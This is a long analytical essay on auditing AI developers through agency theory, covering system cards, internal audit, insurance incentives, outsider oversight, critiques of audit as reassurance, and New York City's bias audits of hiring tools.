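Brundage and colleagues offer Boeing as a warning about companies that check their own work. The American aviation regulator let Boeing itself certify 96 per cent of the parts of the 737 MAX, whose two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure from managers, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Brundage and colleagues would still leave most AI audits to private firms, under public supervision, because they doubt that governments can hire enough experts or keep pace with the technology. They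 also don't want a single institution to hold all the power over AI oversight.

The closest comparison that some proponents of AI auditing draw with accounting is between financial statements and system cards, the reports that developers publish about the properties and risks of new AI systems. In both cases, management writes the document and somebody independent checks it. These proponents also compare safety measures, security measures and records of computing power to a company's internal controls, such as a rule that two people must sign any large payment. A developer might have a rule that nobody releases a model until the safety team has approved the test results. An auditor could pick several recent releases and check whether the approval came before the launch. Checking the control matters as well as checking the card, because a company with careless procedures may publish an accurate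 figure this time and a wrong one next time.

The comparison with financial audit is weaker on criteria, because accounting rules determine what financial statements must contain, whereas developers largely decide what to put in a system card. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that the cards often left out details of the method and sometimes didn't name the outside testers. A developer could pass an audit of its claims by making very few. Brundage and colleagues also give the example of "we thought about safety before deploying this system", a claim that is easy to verify but worth little. They therefore also want audits against laws, industry practice and the company's own policies, but they concede that existing regulation contains few substantive standards.

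The paper cites British and American government institutes that tested models before release and found problems the developers then fixed, as evidence that outsiders can find problems. The institutes tested models by invitation, which is much narrower than the company-wide audits the paper proposes. Several of the paper's authors also work for organisations that test, certify or insure technology, such as METR, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain if demand for audits grew. This makes independent evidence about the benefits of audits more valuable, though it is no reason to reject the argument. So far there is little such evidence.

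### What carries over from older audits

Mökander is more guarded about the comparison with accounting. He agrees that an auditor can check the design and use of an AI system much as an accountant checks transactions, but warns that the analogy "only goes so far", because reasoning by analogy can carry unexamined assumptions from one field into another.

He draws on a change in financial auditing that began in the 1980s. Auditors had mostly checked past transactions against a set of rules, but they began to assess companies' processes for managing risk, so as to prevent trouble. This approach suits AI better than the older one, since a customer cares more about what a system will do next month than about how it performed in last month's test. He also takes from finance the idea that auditors must be independent of the company but work best when it cooperates with them, although independence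 and cooperation are difficult to combine.

He finds as much to learn in safety audits of factories, food and airlines. A safety auditor uses interviews as well as checklists to compare what a business does with what it says it does and with what the law requires. Most accidents with engineered systems start with a flawed specification or with people using the system wrongly, rather than with a broken part, so auditors have to look at how an organisation works as well as at its machines. On this view, an auditor would learn little from a test of a hiring model about whether recruiters ever question its recommendations.

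Safety audits also have a mixed record. Food audits reduce incidents but don't eliminate them. Auditors can end up just ticking boxes, which wastes money and gives people a false sense of security. They also depend on the cooperation of the companies they examine and often struggle to get evidence. Mökander expects trade secrets and privacy law to cause the same problem for AI auditors. He thinks an audit is only as strong as the institutions behind it, and when he wrote in 2023, AI had nothing like the bodies that certify safety inspectors.

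The difference he stresses most is who wants the audit. Investors press managers for audited accounts because their own money is at risk. Governments provide much of the pressure for AI audits, partly, in his view, to maintain their political legitimacy, which depends on how well they handle social and economic problems. This weakens the parallel with the furniture company. A shareholder who relies on a bad audit loses money and has a reason to be more careful next time, but a government may lose nothing until there is a public failure.

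### Auditing for the board

In *Agency Theory and the Internal Audit*, Adams (1994) proposed that agency theory, which accountants had used to explain outside auditors, could also explain why companies have internal auditors and what duties they give them. In this case, the board is the principal and the executives are its agents.

Schuett bases his case on the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing up risk management. The first line is the people who make and sell the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists who help and challenge the first. The third line, internal audit, takes no part in running the business and tells the board whether the other two lines are doing their jobs. At an AI developer, the first line might be the researchers who train a model, and the second a safety team that decides which tests it must pass. If the head of risk tells the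 board that the model is safe enough to release, the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the method behind that judgement.

Schuett gives several reasons why the board might need internal audit. Developers may not test for some dangerous abilities. Results from a laboratory may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary use. The people who test a model are often the people who built it, and they want it released. He is particularly concerned about developers' promises to pause if their safety measures fall short. A pause would be extremely expensive, so everyone involved has a strong incentive to conclude that the measures are adequate. Internal auditors could attend the meetings where people make that judgement, interview staff and read the documents. They could also take reports from engineers who are afraid to complain to a manager.

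Schuett concluded from public information that the frontier developers had no such unit. Two years later, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) still found little evidence of assurance about how these companies run themselves, as opposed to tests of their models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now asks signatories to make somebody responsible for giving the board this assurance, but does not specify who should do the work. Gomez and colleagues set out the choices, starting with what to examine.

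| Level | What auditors examine | How quickly findings go out of date | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous abilities, filters that block harmful answers | Quickly, as people find new ways around the filters | Theft of the model |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, response to incidents | More slowly | How often the filters fail, and whether the company should have released the model |
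| Governance | Who approves a release, what the board hears, who can overrule whom | Slowest | Whether the technical controls work |

Governance is the cheapest level to audit and the least disruptive to the company, so a company might be tempted to audit nothing else. Gomez and colleagues illustrate the danger with the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company. Equifax had policies for handling security incidents and a register of its risks, but its staff had left known weaknesses unrepaired, and attackers exploited them. An auditor who read only the policies could have missed those weaknesses.

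Companies also have to choose who does the auditing and how often. Employees can review the most sensitive material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may not trust their conclusions. An outside firm is quicker to set up and looks more independent, but it knows less about the company and needs access to its secrets. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists when necessary. Monzo, a British bank, began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024. Most industries audit their riskiest areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major AI model comes out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit of models would miss about two releases in three. They suggest keeping the yearly audit for governance and stable systems, and adding special reviews of six to eight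 weeks when something unexpected happens.

All this assumes that the board is willing and able to restrain its managers. If managers dominate the board, the internal auditor reports to the people being audited or to their allies. Schuett acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, regardless of formal reporting lines. Founders can also hold formal control. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove some of the company's directors, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as giving the founders indefinite control through a special share. By his account, they can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. At OpenAI, directors acted against the chief executive, and some of them had to resign after criticism from staff and the public. Better information might have strengthened their case but would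 not have given them more power.

Schuett replies that internal audit should be one check among several. He wants outside auditors to complement it and thinks regulation will eventually be necessary, because developers shouldn't "grade their own homework". This answers the objection only if the outside auditors report to somebody besides the board, such as investors, customers or a regulator. But even a board that managers dominate may benefit from internal audit, because managers are principals too and depend on engineers who know more than they do. The managers of Equifax, for example, would presumably have liked to hear about the unrepaired weaknesses. Internal audit is much less useful when the people at the top already know about a problem and prefer to carry on.

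### Why a developer might pay for an audit

The furniture manager wanted an audit because buyers would otherwise pay less for his shares. An AI developer can face the same pressure from customers. Suppose customers will pay a developer $10 million a year for a coding assistant if they believe the developer tests it properly for security flaws. The testing costs $2 million. Without testing, flaws would cost the customers $3 million a year, so customers who expect the developer to skip the tests will pay only $7 million. Leaving aside its other costs, the developer keeps $7 million if it skips the tests and $8 million if it runs them and customers believe it did. An audit that convinces the customers is therefore worth up to $1 million to the developer. If the audit costs $400,000, the developer keeps $7.6 million.

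The calculation depends on who suffers from the flaws. If $1 million of the damage fell on customers and $2 million on strangers whose data leaked, customers would pay $9 million for the untested product. The developer would then make more money by skipping the tests and would have no reason to buy an audit.

Customers might have other reasons to ask for an audit. Brundage and colleagues argue that few businesses can examine a frontier model themselves, so a shared audit would save each of them the work. It could also help in court, where nobody yet knows exactly what counts as reasonable care in using AI. A business that relied on a recognised audit could show that it had taken care before anything went wrong. Brundage and colleagues also see a danger for developers in a market without audits, where careful companies pay for precautions, careless ones make the same claims for less, and customers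 can't tell them apart.

Mökander gives an example of a fault that companies have good reason to find. A woman couldn't get a job because software used by many recruiters had attached to her file the alleged offence of someone with the same name and postcode. The data company, the employers and the applicant would all have been better off with the right record. In the case of Clearview AI, which collected billions of photographs from social media without consent to build a facial recognition system, people objected to the product's purpose rather than its errors. Mökander thinks companies should welcome audits that cover such ethical questions too, because scandals damage reputations. That is plausible for a company whose customers care, but a company that profits from the practice has less reason to invite an auditor to criticise it.

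Insurers have a direct interest in audit findings because they pay when something goes wrong. Many currently prefer not to cover AI at all. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through American policies for general liability and professional mistakes. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) cites 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, with no product from a state-licensed insurer to replace the cover. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes insurers preparing to exclude AI.

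Part of the explanation may be that insurers can't tell good risks from bad ones. Suppose half of the companies that want cover will each cost an insurer $100,000 a year in claims and the other half $500,000. An insurer that can't distinguish them must charge $300,000 to break even. Many of the safer companies will refuse to pay that, so the insurer will be left mostly with the riskier ones and lose money. If an audit could separate the two groups, the safer companies could buy cover for little more than $100,000 and would be willing to pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues add that premiums would then give the public a rough, regularly updated measure of how risky AI is.

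Some companies are already trying to sell this information. In an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it. Her firm hopes to supply the evidence that underwriters need to set a price. Fortune (2025) reported that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) had raised $15 million to provide insurance, audits and certificates for AI agents. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC recommended that institutions bring in qualified outside assessors when they lack the skill, independence or evidence to review AI themselves. Both companies would profit if people took their advice, though an insurer that certifies its own clients loses money when it certifies a dangerous one.

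Insurance exclusions for AI could weaken or strengthen the demand for audits. An insurer that doesn't cover AI has no reason to ask how safe it is. But a business that learns it isn't covered must bear any losses itself, so it may prefer an audited model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments to decide quickly which exclusions to allow, so that everyone knows who carries the risk. They expect insurance to work mainly for the ordinary risks of using AI and less well for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. If so, insurers will put more pressure on deployers than on developers.

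Investors can punish visible failures. Schuett notes that Alphabet's shares lost 9 per cent, or about $100 billion, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But an audit is supposed to reveal mistakes that investors can't see. Investors also may not want the same caution as everyone else. Some would rather accept a small chance of disaster than miss a profitable release, particularly if they can lose no more than they paid for their shares.

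Brundage and colleagues don't expect market demand alone to get every AI developer audited. Product testing offers some hope, since manufacturers pay for safety marks that shops and customers look for, and the mark of the testing company UL appears on 22 billion products a year. But they observe that it has often taken legal requirements to get every manufacturer to take part. One careless company can also damage the others. After a Chinese producer sold baby formula contaminated with melamine in 2008, thousands of babies went to hospital, and consumers distrusted Chinese milk for at least a decade, even from companies that had done nothing wrong. Similarly, paying for an audit can't protect a careful AI developer from the distrust that a rival's accident could cause.

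Some developers may also have few customers to satisfy. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, which has not made selling its systems a priority. They recommend that governments require audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence, but a developer that doesn't sell to governments could ignore that requirement too. They therefore also consider requiring audits by law for any developer above a set threshold.

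## The case for treating the public as the principal

The audits described so far protect people who deal with the company, such as shareholders, lenders and customers. Much of the harm from AI may fall on people who don't, such as a job applicant rejected by an AI system or the victim of a fraudster who used a chatbot. Neither can pay less for the developer's shares or switch to a rival product. On one view, an audit of an AI company should therefore treat the public as its principal.

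### A launch that pays its owners

Suppose a developer can launch a model that will earn its owners $200 million before any lawsuits. The launch will also cause outsiders $500 million of expected harm, and they will recover $50 million of that from the company through lawsuits. The owners end up $150 million better off and the outsiders $450 million worse off, a combined loss of $300 million.

A manager who is perfectly faithful to the owners launches the model. If the owners send in an auditor, she finds that he has hidden nothing from them and wasted nothing, and the harm to outsiders is unchanged. The audit could even make the harm worse, because a manager who didn't want his name attached to a scandal might have delayed the launch, and closer supervision by the owners would stop him from delaying it.

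Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, such as the harm from a factory that pollutes a river. When an AI system harms outsiders, lawsuits can make its developer bear some of the cost, but often not much. Victims may not know which model was involved, or may each have lost too little to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile. A company also can't pay more than it has, a limit that the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986. A developer worth $100 billion can lose no more in court over a $5 trillion disaster than over a $100 billion one.

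The public doesn't necessarily want the launch stopped. Suppose safeguards costing $60 million would reduce the expected harm to $100 million, and lawsuits would still recover a tenth of the harm.

| | Owners | Outsiders | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No launch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Launch without safeguards | +$150 million | −$450 million | −$300 million |
| Launch with safeguards | +$130 million | −$90 million | +$40 million |

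The owners prefer to launch without safeguards because the safeguards would save them only $40 million in lawsuits. In principle the outsiders could pay for the safeguards, since they would gain $360 million and the owners would lose only $20 million. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people would strike such bargains if bargaining cost nothing. But there may be millions of outsiders, most of whom don't know they are at risk, and the developer has the test results. The outsiders could learn about the risk from an audit, but they would still have to organise and raise the money.

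The table also suggests that these owners would prefer a lenient audit or none, because they lose $20 million if a sound audit leads somebody to insist on safeguards. The manager of the furniture company, by contrast, wanted a sound audit because it raised the price of his shares.

### Creating a demand for the audit

People who hold this view conclude that the law must create the demand for audits. A proposal from interface, a European think tank, would have the European Union's code of practice require outside assessment by default, exempting a developer only if it searches for four weeks and finds no qualified assessor. An article in Tech Policy Press compares this to medicines, which companies must test in clinical trials under rules set by the American drug regulator, whether or not patients demand it.

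They also conclude that the report must reach someone who acts for the public. If it goes only to a board that serves the owners, the directors will read about the $500 million of harm and still approve the launch. A regulator who received it could require the safeguards. Outsiders could also use the report in court, and NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, expects this kind of information to make lawsuits easier to bring. In the example, once lawsuits recovered more than 15 per cent of the harm, the safeguards would save the owners more than their $60 million cost, so the owners would choose them.

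AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own money when they judge how dangerous a developer is. This would help with a disaster that costs more than the developer is worth, up to the limit of the policy. But a liability insurer pays only what the developer legally owes. If a disaster causes $500 million in harm and victims can recover only $50 million, the insurer has little reason to worry about the other $450 million.

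Regulators and victims can't act on harm they never hear about. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents that Freedman and Hadfield (2026) describe as hacking failures. They point out that the public learned of these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would otherwise have discovered them. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification organisations, so he has an interest in that remedy, but his point about hidden information doesn't depend on the remedy.

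### Auditors with no contract

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue that some of the people who examine AI systems should have no contract with the auditee. They have in mind regulators, journalists, academics, law firms and campaign groups. By their definition, a consultant hired by the auditee does not provide external oversight, even if the work is called a "third-party audit".

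One reason Raji and colleagues give is that a contract affects what auditors look for as well as what they are willing to report. Auditors inside a company tend to start with the concerns of its regulators and customers. A company that makes policing software naturally listens to the police who buy it, but people in the areas they patrol may want something different. Raji and colleagues call such people "affected non-users".

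The history of facial recognition supports treating the public as the principal. NIST, the American government's standards institute, tested commercial systems regularly but for years did not compare their errors across demographic groups. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which found that three companies' face-analysis products misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. They used only the products and a better set of photographs, with no confidential information. NIST later made its own comparison and found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

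Other outsiders have had more trouble. According to Raji and colleagues, Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying its advertising, Instagram threatened a German group with legal action, and Clearview AI subpoenaed its critics. Stanford HAI reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for legal protection for outside testing of AI. Raji and colleagues compared thirteen audit and inspection schemes, in fields from organic food to nursing homes, and found that each gave the auditor some access to confidential information. They regard the lack of such access as the greatest weakness of AI auditing.

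One proposal would create an oversight board to vet auditors and set the scope of their work. Auditors could then test a system through a controlled connection without receiving a copy of it, as NIST does with facial recognition. A public registry would hold at least a summary of every audit, so that a company couldn't hide a bad one. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, describes California's new registry, which lists evaluators rather than audits. The proposal also includes a national system for reporting incidents, to help auditors decide where to look. In one study, complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes would do at their next inspection. But people in poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems with their streets, so auditors who rely on complaints might overlook the people who most need their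 help.

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is selective. Most of it comes from other industries and concerns one feature of an audit at a time, but the features may work only together. For example, access may achieve little if the auditor isn't independent.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties organisation, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important ways risks arise, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on audits of hiring tools, whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change much about what employers do, since an employer can comply with such a law without making applicants any better off.

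Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports CDT's observation that companies' own proposals mostly target catastrophic risks, which could leave out harms to civil rights. CDT also warns of "regulatory moats", rules that keep smaller competitors out of a market. Someone must also be able to make companies fix the problems that outside testers find. Bogen, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, says these testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

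### Can the public be a principal?

Unlike the hotel owner, who knew roughly what she wanted from her manager, the public wants many things that conflict. A rejected applicant may want a hiring tool withdrawn while a small employer depends on it. A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Shareholders disagree too, but they can mostly measure results in money, and they vote in proportion to their shares.

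Audit criteria are hard to choose when people want different things. Raji and colleagues point to audits of companies' environmental and social records, which can cover anything from global warming to executive pay. Lin's *Green SOX?* (2026) describes a sprawling industry that vouches for the climate part alone. Raji and colleagues warn that a certificate can become "cheap talk" when nobody is sure what such an audit examines.

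Their answer is to take the criteria from existing law. An auditor could argue for years about whether an advertising platform is biased, but courts know how to decide whether it breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act. Legislators have already made the compromise between landlords and tenants, however imperfectly. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) also argues that evaluation should rest on law, and that it should continue after a system is in use. Relying on law works well for housing and hiring, but less well for questions legislators have yet to decide, such as how much help with cyberattacks a chatbot may give. For those questions, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) suggests the more modest remedy of bringing in several evaluators with different expertise and encouraging them to disclose where they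 disagree.

The public also can't instruct or dismiss a developer. In September 2026 Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the access its employees have. In November the company signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements because nobody was forcing OpenAI to sign them, but says they fall short of the pledge. Members of the public could only complain about the difference, whereas a customer with the pledge in a contract could have sued.

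The law can do for the public what a contract does for the hotel owner. A statute can set out the instructions, a fine can deter misreporting, and a regulator's power to stop a product is close to the owner's power to dismiss the manager. Arrow's wide definition of agency also doesn't require a contract. The ordinary argument for regulating polluters already gives reasons to make a developer pay for harm, and agency theory adds little to them. It is more useful for explaining why the regulator needs an auditor. An inspector can sample the river below a factory, but much of the evidence about an unreleased model is inside the company.

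### The regulator as an agent

A regulator that acts for the public is also an agent, and voters can't easily see what it does. Its staff may want to avoid conflict, get a bigger budget or later work in the industry. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Economists call this capture. A regulator can also overlook things, as NIST did with facial recognition.

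Two episodes in 2026 show how little the public may learn about the government's oversight of AI. In June the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its model Fable 5 days after launch, citing national security. According to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Anthropic disputed the danger and said that the government had shown almost none of its evidence. The public had no way to tell whether the order had prevented a disaster or was a mistake. In September a coalition of advocates asked President Trump, in a letter published by ARI (2026), to release the voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier systems, objecting that the process was confidential.

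Regulators and companies also recruit from the same small group of experts. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, supports having companies disclose evidence about their risks and government bodies check it. One of its writers now works at Anthropic, another at the state agency that receives incident reports under the law, and one of its advisers at OpenAI. These moves aren't evidence of capture, and a regulator needs people who understand the technology, but someone who hopes to move to a developer next year may hesitate to challenge it.

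An imperfect regulator can still be worth having. Suppose a regulator who reads the audit of the $200 million launch insists on safeguards only half the time. The safeguards turn a combined loss of $300 million into a gain of $40 million, so even this regulator is worth $170 million on average, before the cost of the audit and the regulator's own budget. But a regulator who mistakenly banned a harmless product of the same size would waste $200 million. The case for regulation therefore depends on how often the regulator makes each kind of mistake. Public summaries of audits would help people find out, because journalists and rival experts could compare the auditor's findings with the regulator's decisions.

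### Whose interests the board must serve

Another reply is to make outsiders' interests part of the board's job. Stakeholder theory, which R. Edward Freeman set out in 1984, holds that managers should serve everyone the company affects, including employees, suppliers and neighbours. On this view, a board should reject the $200 million launch without safeguards even if no regulator objects. An internal auditor who told the directors about the harm would then be helping them do their duty.

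Company law only partly treats the public as a principal. British directors must consider how their decisions affect the community and the environment, but only while promoting the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders. Many American states allow directors to consider other groups but do not require it. Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout gave stakeholder theory a firmer legal basis in 1999 by arguing that directors should mediate among everyone who has invested labour or money in a company. Their argument applies better to an engineer who has worked at the company for ten years than to a stranger whose data is leaked.

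Michael Jensen, co-author of the theory behind the furniture example, objected in 2001 that a manager who must serve everybody can justify almost anything. He can say he launched for the customers or delayed for the neighbours, and an auditor would have no criteria with which to fault him. The evidence on how directors behave is also discouraging. Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita studied more than a hundred private equity takeovers in states that let directors consider stakeholders' interests. The directors generally bargained for a good price for shareholders, and often for benefits for executives, but obtained little for employees or local communities.

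OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to build wider duties into their structure. Each is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter.

OpenAI's duties go further on safety. When it reorganised in October 2025, under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the business. A committee of the Foundation can also halt a release. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests.

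Under that rule, the board should reject the launch without safeguards if the harm counts as a matter of safety or security. Unfair treatment of older job applicants might not count, and the directors would go back to balancing. The Foundation also has mixed incentives. It received about 26 per cent of the business in the reorganisation, so it has more to spend on its charitable work when the business does well. The two boards also had almost the same members at the time. The attorneys general are more clearly on the public's side, since both are elected and supervise charities on the public's behalf.

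The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, which removes one conflict of interest. But they choose their own successors, and the public has no vote. If the founders can overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz thinks, outsiders depend largely on the founders' good judgement.

Even the balancing duty is hard for outsiders to enforce. In Delaware only shareholders can sue over it, and they must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The rejected applicant could not sue without first buying shares. The company must report at least every two years on how it has served its public benefit and the people it affects, but the law requires it to send the report only to shareholders. A company can write stricter terms into its charter, such as requirements to publish the report and have an outsider certify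 it.

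## The case that audits reassure more than they control

When a company has an outsider certify its report on the public benefit it provides, the public gains only if the certifier examines what could hurt people. Sceptics think auditors rarely do this. They think an audit mostly covers what is easy to check, and that people then trust the company more than the checking justifies.

### Checking the paperwork of control

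Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made the best-known version of this criticism in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). In the 1980s and early 1990s, audits had spread through British public life from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power thought demand for them had grown much faster than the evidence that they worked.

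An auditor can't watch every operation in a hospital, and she might not recognise bad surgery if she saw it. But she can check whether the hospital has a procedure for reviewing deaths, and whether somebody signed the minutes of the last review. So she audits the hospital's quality-control system and relies on it to keep the surgery up to standard. Power calls this the control of control. Mökander thought AI auditors could learn from how auditing shifted from checking transactions to assessing how companies manage risk. Power argues that this shift lets an auditor approve an organisation without examining what it does.

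A hospital may respond to an audit by setting up a small office that produces records for the auditor while the wards carry on as before, which Power calls decoupling. Or the audit may shift the wards' work towards whatever leaves a record, so that nurses spend more time on forms and less with patients, which he calls colonisation. In both cases, a minister can tell critics that the hospital has been audited.

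Audits can reassure more than they control even when nobody cheats. A bad audit usually has no visible result, because most organisations would have got through the year without a disaster anyway. When an organisation does collapse, people tend to blame its auditor and call for stricter audits. Michael Power noticed that failures therefore seldom count against auditing itself.

An auditor of a frontier developer could confirm that the safety team approved every release before launch and never learn whether the team's tests would catch a dangerous model. The report would be accurate and the control would exist, but the public would be no safer if the tests were poor.

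Power's evidence is mostly historical and interpretive, and he did not measure how much difference audits make. The lending studies also suggest that the reassurance from a financial audit has some basis, since Minnis found that audited accounts predicted the next year's cash flow better than unaudited ones. Lenders can learn which accounts to trust by comparing them with the cash that later arrived across thousands of loans, but nobody has a comparable record of which safety procedures prevented an AI disaster.

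### What readers take an opinion to mean

Even a careful audit can mislead people who misunderstand it. Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors deliver. Many people assume a clean opinion on a company's accounts means the company is sound and free of fraud. The auditor gives only reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement, and a company can report honestly that it is close to bankruptcy.

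Better explanations would close only part of the gap. In 1993 Brenda Porter, who surveyed auditors and the public in New Zealand, attributed about a third of it to expectations that no auditor could reasonably meet, half to professional standards that required too little of auditors, and the rest to auditors who fell short of existing standards.

AI products leave more room for misunderstanding, because "audited for bias" can refer to almost any test. Suppose half the hiring tools on the market are biased, and an employer reviews a tool's decisions by hand whenever it thinks the chance of bias is above 20 per cent. Without audits, it reviews every tool's decisions. Now suppose auditors pass all the fair tools and nine in ten of the biased ones, so that out of 100 tools, 95 pass and 45 of those are biased. The chance of bias in a tool that passed is then 47 per cent, but if the employer believes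 that auditors catch nine in ten biased tools, it will put the chance at 9 per cent and stop its reviews.

The audit has caught five biased tools, but it has also ended human review of 45 others. The harm comes from the audit's false credibility. An employer that knew how weak the audit was would have kept reviewing the tools that passed, and the audit would have done a little good.

HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, is an example. It commissioned an audit of its assessments from the consultancy ORCAA and defined the scope itself, according to *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024). Critics later accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's analysis. HireVue stopped using facial analysis only after a campaign group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency.

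### When the agent already meant well

Other critics think audits can damage good behaviour. The furniture company's manager refits his office whenever he can get away with it, but according to stewardship theory, which James Davis, David Schoorman and Lex Donaldson set out in 1997, some managers get more satisfaction from their organisation's success than from a nicer office. They call such a manager a steward. If the owners watch him closely, he may feel distrusted and start to behave like the self-interested manager they feared.

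The deterrence condition can accommodate this. Let m be what the manager would pay to avoid betraying the owners. He leaves the office alone when

p × d × F + m ≥ g.

His gain from the refit, g, was $30,000. If m is $35,000, he won't refit even if nobody checks. Suppose the owners bring in an auditor who has a 30 per cent chance of catching him, and the fine is $60,000. The expected fine is then $18,000. If the suspicion offends him so much that m falls to $10,000, the left side comes to only $28,000, which is less than g, so the audit causes the refit it was meant to prevent.

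Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld found something similar in a laboratory experiment published in 2006. One player chose how much money to give up for another player's benefit, and the other could leave the choice free or impose a minimum. Players gave less on average under a low minimum than when the choice was free. The difference shrank as the minimum rose, because a higher minimum forced selfish players to give more.

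Results from a real workplace were less favourable to trust. Daniel Nagin and colleagues (2002) varied how closely a telephone fundraising company seemed to monitor its callers. A sizeable share cheated more when monitoring seemed to fall, though many did not. An owner who can't tell the two groups apart may reasonably decide to monitor everyone, even if she loses some goodwill.

At an AI developer, stewardship theory applies best to the staff. An engineer who joined because she worries about safety might write a frank memo about a risky model, but leave out the worst parts if she knows an outside auditor will read it. That would be a serious drawback of auditing, though the laboratory experiment is only indirect evidence for it. The theory is a weaker argument against audits meant to protect the public, because a manager can be a faithful steward for the shareholders and still launch the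 model that earns them $150 million and costs outsiders $450 million.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City provides the longest test of compulsory AI audits. Its Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that screens candidates with such software must have it independently audited every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the software.

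The auditor compares how often a tool favours applicants of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. Dividing the women's rate of 40 per cent by the men's rate of 50 per cent gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. American federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.3 complies with it by publishing the number, although other laws still forbid discrimination. The audits also don't have to cover age or disability, so a perfect result would not have settled Derek Mobley's claim that Workday's platform rejected him because of his age.

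Few employers seem to have published anything at first. In a study reported in *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The students and researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Even among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, only 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the whole city.

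Wright and colleagues explain why nobody could know whether the other 373 employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer with no audit online might not use such a tool, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have an audit and be hiding it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell whether an employer that posts no audit is breaking the law or has no duty under it.

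Employers had a good reason not to publish a bad result, because a rejected applicant's lawyer could use a low impact ratio as evidence. The maximum penalty under Local Law 144 is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation, and a discrimination case could cost much more. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. In the reports that remained public, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, but auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that test.

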